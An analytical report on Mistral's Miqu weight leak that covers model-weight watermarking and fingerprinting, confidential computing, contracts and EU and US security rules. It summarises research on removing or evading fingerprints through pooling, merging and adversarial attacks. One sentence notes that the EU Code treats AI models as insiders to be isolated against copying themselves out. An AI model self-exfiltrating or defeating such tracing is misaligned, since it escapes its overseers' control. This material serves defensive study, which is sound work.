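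Renting could have prevented the Miqu leak only if Mistral had sold the model through a cloud platform instead of delivering the weights. Mistral announced its Azure deal with Microsoft on 26 February 2024, exactly a month after miqudev's first upload. Even with a cloud option, some customers would have insisted on running the model themselves.

Mistral has since moved partly to its own hardware. Since early 2026 it has trained models in its own 40-megawatt data centre south of Paris, VentureBeat reported, and it planned a smaller site nearby for running them. Owning the machines makes it easier to meet SL3's rule against sharing them with other organisations, but it also makes Mistral responsible for guards, locks, repairs and spare parts that a cloud company would otherwise handle. Lacroix said the company's work there includes "fixing compute trays and fixing fibers", so more people now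 need physical access to the hardware.

### The €3 billion round

By late February 2024, Mistral had raised €490 million, most of it in its December round. Orrick, the law firm that advised the company, said in its notice *Shaping the Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2023) that the round was meant "to bolster its team and infrastructure".

If a security specialist costs €150,000 a year, including taxes and equipment, six people to cover one post at all hours would cost €900,000 a year, or 0.23% of Mistral's December round. A team of 24 would cost €3.6 million, a little under 1%, so Mistral could evidently afford the staff. SL3 also requires dedicated machines, a second layer of defence and some lost research time. No public estimate of the full cost seems to exist.

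Mistral had little time to hire security staff with the new money. Orrick announced the round on 11 December 2023, less than seven weeks before the first Miqu upload. Mistral advertised for an offensive security engineer on 1 April 2026, and the post was still listed on 24 May, almost eight weeks later. The vacancy may have closed before the listing came down, but senior specialists often take that long to hire, and they then have to work out a notice period and learn the company's systems. The customer may also have received its copy of the model before the money arrived, since Mistral had finished pretraining it in September.

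That excuse no longer applied by September 2026, when Mistral raised another €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion. The same 24 people would cost 0.12% of the €3 billion each year. Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists research, computing capacity, infrastructure and commercial growth as uses for the money. Deutscher's (2026) *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round* mentions computing infrastructure and international expansion. Neither mentions security, but companies rarely itemise it in such announcements, and "infrastructure" could include a good deal of it.

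Mistral's job adverts are slightly better evidence of its priorities. The team lead it advertised for in 2026 was to secure its systems "without compromising on velocity or innovation", and Mistral tells applicants on its careers page to "ship early and accelerate". Some of the strongest security measures do slow work down. SL4's 24-hour wait before changes to sensitive code, for example, costs almost nothing to set up but delays everyone who works on that code, and even a company that has raised €3 billion may be unwilling to accept such delays.

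Heavy spending may not be enough at the top of RAND's scale, too. RAND points out that Google, Microsoft and several American intelligence agencies suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily. A state agency that has already developed a way to break into a widely used program can also use it against one more company for far less than it cost to develop. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. Mistral had raised about $531 million in total by February 2024, which is within that range.

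It may still be reasonable for Mistral to give weight secrecy a low priority. Deutscher described Medium 3.5 as its flagship model in September 2026, and anyone could already download the weights. The company still has to protect its unreleased models and the models it customises for clients using their private data. It now has enough people and money to build a security team for those models, which it could not have staffed in January 2024.

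## Protecting weights that a customer holds

The employee who leaked Miqu worked for one of Mistral's customers, and a larger security team would have protected only Mistral's own computers. A developer that ships weights can mark each copy to trace a leak, or deliver the model in a form that the customer can run but not copy. Marks are now easy to add and fairly durable, but they only help after a leak. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in a machine's memory, could stop an ordinary employee from uploading the weights, and on recent hardware it slows the model only slightly. It protects less well against a customer willing to tamper with the machine.

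### How a weight watermark works

A weight watermark is a message hidden in a model's weights. *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (Uchida, Nagai and colleagues, 2017) introduced the basic method. It uses a list *w* of weights from one layer, a message *b* of *T* bits, and a secret matrix *X* of random numbers, with one row for each bit and one column for each weight.

To read a bit, the owner multiplies each weight by the matching number in that bit's row and adds up the results. The bit is 1 if the total is zero or more, and 0 if it is negative.

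Suppose *w* is (0.2, −0.1, 0.4) and a row of *X* is (1, 2, −1). The total is 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.4, so the bit is 0. To make the bit 1, the owner has to change the weights, for example to (0.4, 0.1, 0.4), which raises the total to 0.2. A real layer has thousands or millions of weights, so each has to change only a little.

Uchida and colleagues made these changes during training. Training normally adjusts the weights to reduce a cost, E₀, which measures the model's mistakes. They added a second cost, E_R, for bits that do not match the message:

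E(w) = E₀(w) + λE_R(w)

λ, which was 0.01 in the paper's tests, sets how strongly E_R influences training. To calculate E_R, the training program converts each bit's total into a number y between 0 and 1. If the bit should be 1, the penalty is −log y, which is about 0.1 when y is 0.9 and 2.3 when y is 0.1. If the bit should be 0, the penalty is −log(1 − y). Training therefore pushes *Xw* towards *b* while the model learns its task. Editing the weights after training made the model worse. But a large network has many settings that work about equally well, and the penalty steers training towards one that carries the message.

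In one test, a small image classifier carrying a 256-bit message misclassified 7.97% of test images, compared with 8.04% without the message. The message was still complete after 65% of the network's parameters were removed.

An unrelated model would produce random bits. If the *T* bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the chance that all of them match is 2^−T, or about 1 in 4.3 billion for 32 bits. If 32 bits behaved like only 16 independent ones, the chance would rise to 1 in 65,536.

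### A different code for each customer

A customer fingerprint is a watermark that differs for each recipient. Uchida and colleagues suggested making one by fine-tuning each copy separately. If a developer gives each of 20 customers a different 32-bit code, an unrelated model matches one of the codes with probability 20/2^32, or about 5 in a billion.

A leaked copy may be damaged, so the developer might accept a match with a few wrong bits. Accepting up to three wrong bits out of 32 raises the chance of a false match to about 1 in 39,000. That is still small, but a longer code would be safer if the developer wanted to accuse a customer in court. Confusing two customers is less of a concern, because random 32-bit codes differ in 16 places on average.

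Fine-tuning a large model again for every customer is slow. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, instead added a 128-bit message directly to one layer of a finished language model, which took 0.1 seconds on one Nvidia A100 processor. The message could record when and where the developer made the copy. They chose changes that further training would be unlikely to undo, then fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens. Fewer than 3% of the stored bits flipped, and an error-correcting code, which uses spare bits to repair mistakes, recovered the whole message. The training run was short, and they did not test whether someone could remove the mark deliberately.

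### Quantisation and further training

Leaked models rarely stay as the developer delivered them, as Miqu's many derivatives show.

Quantisation does little harm to a watermark because the rounding errors mostly cancel out. Suppose each bit of the watermark depends on 10,000 weights, the watermark moves each weight by 0.01 in the right direction, and rounding then moves each by about 0.1 in a random direction. The watermark adds 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 to the total, while the rounding errors typically add √10,000 × 0.1 = 10.

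Liu, Shin and Wang (2026) ran the most thorough recent test in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, and they mention the Mistral leak as one of the problems they want to solve. Their watermarking method works on mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts.

Each customer's code has 16 positions with four possible symbols at each, which gives 4^16 possible codes, as many as 32 bits allow. Liu and colleagues trained a small adapter for every combination of position and symbol, 64 in all. When a prompt begins with a secret phrase, the adapter makes the router select a particular expert that it would otherwise seldom use. To prepare a customer's copy, the developer adds the 16 adapters for that customer's code to the weights, with no further training.

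An owner that has the leaked file can read the code in two ways. It can enter the secret phrases and see which experts the router picks, or subtract the original weights from those in the file and work out which adapters are present. In tests on five models from Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and AllenAI, both methods identified every undamaged copy, even among 10,000 customers.

The marks also survived most changes. When Liu and colleagues quantised the marked weights, the router method failed only at 2 or 3 bits per weight, where the models became unusable. After 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, the method still read at least 98% of the code. Deleting the least-used quarter of the experts reduced that share to 69–77%, but the owner could still recover the full code from the weights.

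Liu and colleagues describe the loss of quality as negligible, which slightly understates it. The marked models kept 96.9% of the originals' accuracy on average, but Moonshot's model fell from 67.4% to 62.7% on school mathematics problems, and DeepSeek's fell from 45.7% to 38.3% on a reading test. A startup might hesitate to sell a copy that was noticeably worse than the model it advertised. The method also would not have worked on Miqu, because Miqu used Llama 2's architecture and had no experts to choose between, though it might suit Mixtral.

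### Marks that the owner reads by asking questions

If someone runs a leaked model as a service, the owner may never see the weight file. The owner can still check for a mark by sending prompts if the developer has taught the model secret pairs of questions and answers. Researchers often call these pairs fingerprints, even when every copy of the model has the same ones.

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, taught Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, up to 24,576 such pairs without much loss of quality. Each pair was an ordinary-looking question with a sensible but unlikely answer. When they inserted 8,192 pairs and then fine-tuned the model on a standard set of instructions, over 60% of the pairs survived, far more than an owner needs to recognise its model.

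Merging is a harder test because it dilutes the marked weights with unmarked ones. *DNF* (2026) compares several methods on a Mistral model. Merging largely removed one method's marks when the marked model made up half of the blend, and fine-tuning removed them completely. Another method, whose secret questions contain rare word fragments, kept more of its marks after merging and all of them after fine-tuning. *FPEdit* (2025) found that nearly all of its own method's marks in Llama 2 models survived quantisation, but fewer survived merging as the share of the unmarked model grew. In the same paper, one rival method kept all its marks in every blend.

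Merges that stack layers should do less damage to a mark in the weights. The 103-billion-weight model that wolfram built from Miqu contains all 80 of Miqu's layers at least once, so a mark in any single layer would still be there, and the owner could find it if they knew where to look.

### When several customers pool their copies

Two customers can compare their copies to find where the weights differ, and those differences include the marks. They can also average the weights, which weakens these differences and leaves the rest unchanged.

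*FedOT* (2026), a study of image generators, shows this effect. Averaging two copies cut the accuracy of the bits that identify the customer by 0.216, and averaging three cut it by 0.321. The mark that identifies the owner was barely affected, because every copy carried the same one. The owner could still prove the model was its own but would find it harder to identify who had leaked it. *BlackCATT* (2026), which studies models that several parties train together, also concludes that standard marks are inherently vulnerable to pooling.

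Developers can defend against this by letting the codes overlap. Nasery and colleagues simulated 2,048 customers and randomly gave each one about 500 of 2,048 secret pairs, with a 24.3% chance of receiving any given pair. Three colluding customers would share about 29 pairs (2,048 × 0.243^3), which they could not find by comparing copies because all three copies give the same answer. A typical innocent customer's copy has only about 7 of those 29. In the tests, the owner almost always identified at least one of the three.

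Protecting against larger groups takes many more pairs. The number that Nasery and colleagues can prove is enough is about 770 times larger for groups of five than for groups of three. They argue that large groups are unlikely because answering each question with five models costs five times as much as using one.

That argument does not apply to averaged weights, because they need to run only once. Liu and colleagues tested averaging with codes of different lengths. The table shows the largest group from which the owner identified at least one member in every trial.

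| Code | 100 customers | 1,000 customers | 10,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 positions, 4 symbols | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 16 positions, 4 symbols | 30 | 8 | 5 |
| 12 positions, 16 symbols | 100 | 64 | 20 |

Even the shortest code would protect a startup with a few dozen customers well. Pooling would also require employees at several companies to trust one another with a serious breach of contract, and Mensch blamed only one employee for the Miqu leak.

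*Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes marks that make a model unusable if someone creates it by averaging several marked copies. This prevents one kind of misuse instead of only tracing it. But the marks would not stop someone from leaking a single copy, and the tests were on image generators.

### Deliberate removal

Most of these tests cover accidental damage or attacks that a mark's own designers thought of. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested what a dishonest company could do if it ran a marked model as a service and knew how the marking method worked but not the secret questions. Their attacks evaded all ten methods they tried while keeping the model useful. None of the secret questions revealed the mark for eight of the methods, and 94% and 65% failed to reveal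 it for the other two.

The eight included *FPEdit*'s method and the one Nasery had helped design earlier that year. Developers should therefore be sceptical when a mark's inventors call it robust.

These results cover only marks that the owner reads by asking the model questions. Anyone could download Miqu, so Mistral could have read a mark directly from the file, but such marks can also fail. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that an attacker can overwrite marks made with Uchida's method, or rearrange a model's weights so that the model works as before but the mark no longer lines up. The paper's method ties the mark to quantities that such rearrangement does not change, and gives each customer a separate key. The paper reports that this mark resisted every attack tried on Llama 3, Phi 3 and Gemma models, but these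 were again the designers' own tests.

### Tracing a leak without stopping it

A marked model runs as well for a thief as for a customer. The owner can read the mark only after finding a copy, and by then other people may have downloaded it. If the leaker privately gives the file to a competitor that never offers it to the public, the owner may have no copy to check.

A customer fingerprint identifies only the company that received the weights. If ten administrators at a bank could reach the file, the fingerprint cannot show which of them uploaded it, or whether any of them did, since an intruder might have taken it from the bank's servers. New methods make it easy for a developer to mark a separate copy for each administrator, but this doesn't help if the administrators share one storage folder, as they often do.

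Marks can still deter some leaks if people know about them. According to Mensch, Mistral's copy was watermarked, and the employee leaked it anyway. Perhaps nobody had told the employee about the watermark, or perhaps the employee was eager to share a good model and didn't think about being caught. Marks also help the developer identify which customer to stop supplying. Brown and colleagues judged marks the most attractive of the three defences they studied because marks are cheap and work reasonably well.

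### Keeping the file

A developer can most reliably stop a customer's staff from leaking weights by selling hosted access and never sending the weights. But it then loses clients that insist on running the model themselves. Those clients could provide a large share of income for a startup whose early customers were mostly banks.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is an attempt to give such clients a model they can run on their own premises but cannot copy. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe the hardware. To protect a developer's weights on a customer's machine, it would work like this:

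1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the customer the encrypted file, but keeps the key.
2. The customer's machine starts a protected virtual machine, a sealed-off computer within the computer, with software that the developer has approved. The main processor encrypts its memory with keys that the rest of the machine never receives.
3. The hardware calculates a short code from the software it has loaded and signs it, using a key that leads back to the chip's manufacturer. The AI processor provides a signed report of its own. This proof of the machine's state is called attestation.
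4. The developer's server checks the signatures and compares the code with the one for the approved software. If anything differs, it refuses to continue.
5. If everything matches, the server sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected virtual machine.
6. The software decrypts the weights there and sends them to the AI processor over an encrypted link. The customer receives the model's answers but never sees the decrypted weights.

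An administrator who copied the file from the disk would get only the encrypted version. The developer also regains some of the control it has over a hosted model, because it can refuse to send the key the next time the machine starts.

Attestation proves which software is running but not that it is safe. If the approved program has a command for saving the weights, or a flaw that lets someone read them, encryption won't protect them. The customer may also want to change the model, as some of Mistral's customers can, so the approved software has to include fine-tuning tools that cannot export the result. A defence ministry that keeps its computers off the internet would have trouble with step 5, because the machine has to reach the developer's server to get the key.

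### The cost in speed

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured how much confidential computing slowed two models on one H100 processor in Google's cloud. Mistral 7B's output fell from 1,459 tokens a second to 1,239, or 15%. The output of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model from Alibaba, fell by 17.5%. Users also waited longer for the first word of an answer, by 22% for Mistral and 28% for Qwen3. The paper gives the drops in output as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the slower speed. Those percentages are roughly how much extra hardware a customer would need to make up the loss.

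Asad and Grunseid, who work at the vendor Confidential.ai, found much smaller slowdowns on Nvidia's newer B200 processors. A model with 229 billion weights ran about 1.5% slower on four processors and about 3% slower on eight. With standard software, the slowdown was sometimes 30% to 40%.

The difference comes mainly from how the software sends instructions to the AI processor. Each instruction takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode because it travels over an encrypted channel. In one test, a program sent 181 separate instructions for each step of output, and each step took 2.41 times as long as normal. When the program bundled the instructions together, each step took 1.04 times as long. Training on eight processors was 10% to 13% slower because the processors exchange a lot of encrypted data.

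Speed is therefore no longer a good reason for a customer with new hardware and a capable supplier to refuse confidential computing. A startup may lack the engineers to tune the software, though, and would then have to buy that work. Neither study tested the security itself, and Wang and colleagues ran their tests without Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the machine.

### Physical access

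The main known weakness of protected memory matters most for self-deployment, because exploiting it requires physical access to the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, which extract secrets using a device placed between the memory and the rest of the machine. Both work because current processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way. Fixing this requires changes to the processors.

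These attacks require physical access to the machine, so *TEE Anchor* considers guarded data centres much safer. A bank's server room may be just as well guarded against strangers, but the bank controls who can enter. Confidential computing therefore protects well against a customer's careless or over-enthusiastic employees, but poorly against a customer that decides to take the weights or a spy agency with someone in the building.

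A customer and a developer could compromise by renting confidential machines from a cloud company. The customer's staff would have no physical access to the machines, the developer would not see the customer's documents, and the cloud company would have to attack its own hardware to read the weights or the documents. This might satisfy a bank that worries about the developer seeing its data, but not a ministry that refuses to run the model in anyone else's building.

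*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) presents confidential computing as a way for developers to run closed-weight models on hardware they do not own, including customers' servers. The paper's contributors, more than 20 leaders and experts, ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security measures. But the paper says there is a substantial gap between demonstrations and working products, and that the industry has no common standard for attestation.

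### Secure weight modules

A more ambitious idea, which the experts ranked eighth, is a secure weight module. This is tamper-proof hardware designed specifically to guard weights against theft or misuse. It resembles the sealed device that RAND proposed for SL5. Sella Nevo led RAND's study and is a senior author of the newer agenda, so the two proposals are not independent.

Banks already store encryption keys in tamper-resistant modules, but a model's weights are far larger than a key. A module that protects weights would also have to contain the AI processors, because sending the weights to an outside processor would expose them. It would resemble a sealed server, and someone would need a way to repair it without exposing the weights.

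A startup could not realistically design such a module. It would have to wait for a chip company to sell one and then persuade customers to buy it. Gekker and colleagues describe the module as something the industry should develop, so for now developers that ship weights have to rely on confidential computing, marks and contracts.

### What a contract can do

A contract can forbid copying the weights, name the people who may use them, require the customer to keep logs, and let the developer inspect the customer's servers. It can also require the customer to report a leak quickly and delete the weights after a trial period.

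It is unclear whether Mistral currently requires clients to keep self-deployed weights confidential, or whether it tells them that their copies carry watermarks. Duties to protect weights would more naturally appear in the commercial licence that a client buys for self-deployment than in Mistral's published terms of service, but no signed licence of this kind appears to be public. The *Mistral Transparency Report*, from the Stanford University research centre CRFM, quotes a clause from the terms of service, but that clause covers what Mistral may do with its customers' data, not what customers must do with Mistral's weights.

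It is also unclear how much money Mistral could have recovered after the leak. Damages for breach of contract generally compensate for losses the victim can prove. Suppose a startup expected to sell €2 million of access to a model over the next year and can show that a leak cost it 10% of that. Its claim is worth €200,000 before legal fees. If the contract limits the customer's liability to the €50,000 it paid, the startup may get no more than that. Mistral would have struggled to prove a large loss on a model that was already old.

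Mistral's contract was presumably with the employer, so Mistral might have needed other grounds to sue the employee, who probably could not have paid for a serious loss anyway. European Union law protects a trade secret only if the company took reasonable steps to keep it secret, and Mensch's statement that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly" would have helped a defendant argue that it had not. A copyright claim would also have been uncertain, because it is disputed whether anyone owns the copyright in weights that a machine produced.

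A developer could avoid some of these problems by agreeing in advance on a fixed payment for any leak. That would give the customer a reason to control its own staff, which matters more than the money because the developer cannot retrieve a leaked file. But a large bank is unlikely to accept a heavy penalty from a startup that needs its business.

### What each measure would have changed in January 2024

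| Measure | Would it have stopped the upload? | What else would have changed | Could Mistral have used it then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership watermark | No | Mistral could have proved the model was its own, which Mensch admitted anyway | Yes |
| Customer fingerprint | No | Mistral could have identified the customer, and may have done so this way | Yes, though most tests on language models came later |
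| Separate mark for each administrator | Only if it deterred the employee | Mistral might have identified the person as well as the company | Yes, if the administrators did not share a copy |
| Hosted access only | Yes | The customer would have had to send its data to Mistral or give up the model | Yes, from December 2023 |
| Confidential computing | Probably | The employee would have had only an encrypted file | Hardly, since RAND judged it not yet ready for commercial use on AI chips |
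| Secure weight module | Yes, if it worked as intended | The customer could have kept its data in-house | No, nobody made one |
| Stricter contract | Probably not | Mistral would have had a stronger claim against the customer | Yes, if the customer had agreed |

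## What laws and codes require of smaller developers

No AI law required Mistral to protect Miqu's weights in January 2024. The EU, California and New York have since adopted rules on weight security, but these apply mainly to the largest models or the richest companies, and none sets a specific level of protection. A startup like Mistral in early 2024, with about 25 employees and a model built on Llama 2, would fall outside all of them.

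The rules partly measure models by training compute, the total number of calculations (operations) that processors perform to train them.

| Text | Who has security duties | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with "systemic risk" models, usually those above 10^25 operations | Measures that meet a goal the developer sets | Voluntary, though the law behind it is binding |
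| California's SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow their own security practices | Took effect in January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same thresholds | Publish a framework that explains their security practices | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | Six large companies | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Voluntary, with a first deadline of 31 December 2026 |

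### The EU's security commitment

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can designate others. Developers must give these models adequate cybersecurity, but the Act does not define "adequate". A voluntary code gives more detail. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the code, and developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Developers who do not sign must show compliance another way.

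The chapter on safety and security, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, contains ten commitments. The sixth concerns "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft", so it covers leaks as well as break-ins. A signatory first sets a security goal, which specifies the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include insiders and outside attackers other than states. The signatory then adopts the measures in an appendix, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives. For unreleased weights, the measures include:

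- a register of every device and location where the weights are stored
- alerts when someone copies the weights to a device the company does not manage
- encryption of stored and transported copies, with the keys on a dedicated security chip
- confidential computing "as appropriate"
- a check at least every six months of which people and programs have access

To guard against insiders, the company must run background checks on employees and contractors who have access to unreleased weights or might reasonably get it. It must also train staff to recognise and report insider threats, and periodically test employees' integrity. Samwald and colleagues also count AI models as possible insiders, so the company must isolate them to stop them from copying themselves to outside systems.

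All of this concerns people who work for the developer. The register would presumably include a customer's server, since it covers all copies, and the duty to protect the weights continues while a customer holds a secret copy. But none of the security measures mentions a customer's staff, so a developer could vet all its own employees and still have a customer's employee leak a model, as happened to Mistral with Miqu. RAND's list of attack vectors also omits customers' staff.

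### The missing SL3 floor

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published that March, would have required signatories to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent", and to implement stricter measures in line with SL4 if they foresaw attacks by leading state agencies (OC4). The final text dropped both requirements and mentions RAND only as an example of guidance that signatories can compare their measures with when they report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.

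The final version still names the kinds of attacker that SL3 is meant to stop, but it lets each signatory decide how strong an attacker to plan for. A signatory could plan for a much weaker gang than RAND's OC3 grade describes and still have a security goal. The final version tells companies to limit how many people have direct access to the weights, but it doesn't give a number.

The draft listed its measures as illustrative examples. The final appendix is firmer in this respect because it makes them the default, and a signatory that departs from one must justify the alternative to the AI Office. A small company may find the appendix easier to follow than SL3, which requires a large security team.

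The draft also protected "associated assets" such as training code and algorithmic insights, but the final measures mostly cover the weights. The draft could have covered the kind of internal code that attackers reached at Mistral in May 2026, but the final version does not clearly cover it.

### When the duty does not apply

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The third draft's security commitment had no such exemption. The duty to protect a model ends once its weights are publicly available for download or the developer has securely deleted them.

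The exemption seems to apply no matter who published the weights. Read literally, it would end the duty to protect a model once that model leaked, and would also cover every less capable model. This fits the logic of the exemption, since attackers can use a leaked model as easily as one released on purpose. But one company's security failure could then relieve its competitors of their duties.

Mistral Large 4 shows how briefly the duty to guard weights can last for a company that publishes its best models. Mistral opened a public preview of the model on 6 October 2026. It planned to publish the weights on 27 October, after testing by developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). It released them on 29 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter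 Large 4 model*), 23 days after the preview opened. Mistral also had to guard the weights during about two months of training, so the whole period was probably around three months.

Large 4 probably exceeds the EU's compute threshold. Mistral trained it on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors. If each performed 10^15 useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum speed at 16-bit precision, two months of training would take about 2 × 10^25 operations (4,000 × 10^15 × 5.2 million seconds). That is twice the EU threshold and a fifth of the American one. Training at lower precision could have doubled the total, which would still be well below the American threshold.

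It is harder to tell whether Large 4 was exempt because it was less capable than a free model. On DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, Mistral reported 62% for the preview and 61% for GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks, the preview scored 28% and GLM-5.3 scored 40%. Mistral says Large 4 reached 41% on the same test after three more weeks of training. Yet on the company's own chart of cybersecurity skills, the finished model scored 51%, behind two open-weight models at 56% and 57%.

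A lawyer could therefore argue that the preview was exempt, or that the finished model was, depending on which test mattered. The security exemption lacks two conditions that the Code sets elsewhere for treating a new model as no riskier than an older one. Under those conditions, a signatory must show that the new model scores no higher on any relevant benchmark, beyond negligible differences, and must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm.

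A leak during those three weeks would have done Mistral limited damage. The company thanked its "early-access customers" for their feedback but did not say whether any had received the weights. If a customer's employee had posted the preview, the public would have got a weaker version of a model that Mistral was about to publish. Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download, giving companies more control* (2026) describes clients who want to run Large 4 on their own computers. They no longer need a secret copy, and Mistral can still sell to them. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that the company was pitching the model to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI.

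### For and against the exemption

The case for the exemption is that an attacker gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free to download. Guarding the weaker model would take money and staff from a startup for almost no public benefit. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, as Bengio and colleagues' estimate suggests, most startups that are a year or more behind the leaders would qualify for the exemption.

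One problem with calling a model "less capable" is that capability varies by task, as Large 4's scores show. A model that is worse at most things could be better at a dangerous one, such as designing viruses. If its developer relied on secrecy instead of removing dangerous material from the training data, a stolen copy could also be more dangerous than a stronger model that was prepared for release.

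Timing is a more practical problem, because a company that waits until a model loses its exemption will not have time to build the defences the model then needs. A startup does not know how capable its next model will be until it has trained it. Mistral's Large 4 went from well behind GLM-5.3 to slightly ahead of it on Terminal-Bench in three weeks, while the company's advert for an offensive security engineer was still open after almost eight weeks.

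The exemption makes sense for models that are clearly behind on every dangerous skill, which probably covers most startups' models today. But a startup that is close to overtaking the best open-weight models should prepare as if the duty applied, because it is too late to start once someone has copied the weights.

### Miqu and the compute threshold

Miqu would have escaped the EU's duties because of the small amount of computing behind it. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token: two to calculate the model's prediction and four to work out how to change the weight. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens, so the largest version took:

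6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10^23 operations

This is about a twelfth of the 10^25 threshold. Mistral then trained the model further, on an unknown number of tokens. To reach the threshold, it would have needed about 22 trillion more tokens, or 11 times as many as Meta used. Mistral trained its first model on about 500 processors. Even if these were all Nvidia H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed, the extra training would have taken about a year and a half. Mistral finished pretraining within four months of hiring its first employee, so it cannot have come close to the threshold.

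The capability exemption might not have helped Mistral, because early testers mostly rated Miqu at least as good as Mixtral, which was among the best models anyone could download at the time. A model can therefore be better than anything free and still be too small for the law to cover, particularly if its developer saved computing power by starting from someone else's weights.

### What the Code eases for small companies

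Samwald and colleagues make several allowances for small and medium-sized enterprises and for "small mid-caps". EU law generally limits small and medium-sized enterprises to fewer than 250 employees and small mid-caps to fewer than 750, with further limits on turnover or assets. Mistral was far below both limits in February 2024 but exceeded the employee limits in May 2026, when it had 1,000 employees.

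Companies within the limits can give less detail in their reports on each model, have one board member oversee risk instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations. The preamble adds that simplified ways of complying should be possible in general and that small companies may be exempt from some reporting.

This list does not clearly include security. Neither the security commitment nor its appendix mentions company size. A startup could cite the general wording of the preamble, or the rule that lets any signatory replace a measure because of the signatory's "organisational context and digital infrastructure", but the replacement must achieve the same objective. For example, a company of 25 could pay an outside firm to monitor for intrusions, but it could not skip monitoring because it was small.

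### Who has signed

As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. They include Mistral and other specialist AI developers such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Cohere and Pleias. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta had declined to sign and that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which make some of the strongest open-weight models, are not on the list.

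A startup's signature on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is weak evidence that it protects its weights. The Commission describes the code's safety and security chapter as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, so many of the smaller signatories probably have no commitments about weights that currently apply to them. Companies covered by the chapter send their security reports to the AI Office, and outsiders normally cannot read them.

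### California and New York

California's legislators chose to spare small companies in *California SB 53* (2025), which includes a finding that legislation should avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Another finding acknowledges that these companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that the state may then need more laws.

SB 53 defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The total includes computing for the original model and any later fine-tuning, but Llama 2's training used only about 1/119 of the threshold. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

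Only the large developers have a duty to secure weights. They must publish and follow a framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". This covers insiders, but the law sets no minimum standard of protection. A company that honestly described weak protections and kept to them would appear to comply.

The revenue test leaves out startups that have plenty of investment but few sales, because investment does not count as revenue. At 10^15 useful operations a second, 10^26 operations take about 28 million processor-hours, which would cost $83 million at $3 an hour. Mistral raised many times that amount, €3 billion, in September 2026. A startup could therefore train a model as large as those of the biggest developers and have no duty under SB 53 to protect the weights. It would still have to publish basic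 facts about the model on release and report certain incidents to the state.

Under SB 53, developers must report unauthorised access to or removal of model weights only if it causes death or injury, so they would not have to report a leak like Miqu. The law also does not count a model as deployed if the developer shares it with someone mainly for evaluation. A company could therefore send weights to an early-access customer for testing without first publishing anything about the model.

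New York's RAISE Act was stricter as first passed. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). It also covered smaller models if the developer had spent at least $5 million distilling them from a frontier model. Developers had to adopt "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A well-funded startup with no revenue could have had to meet that standard.

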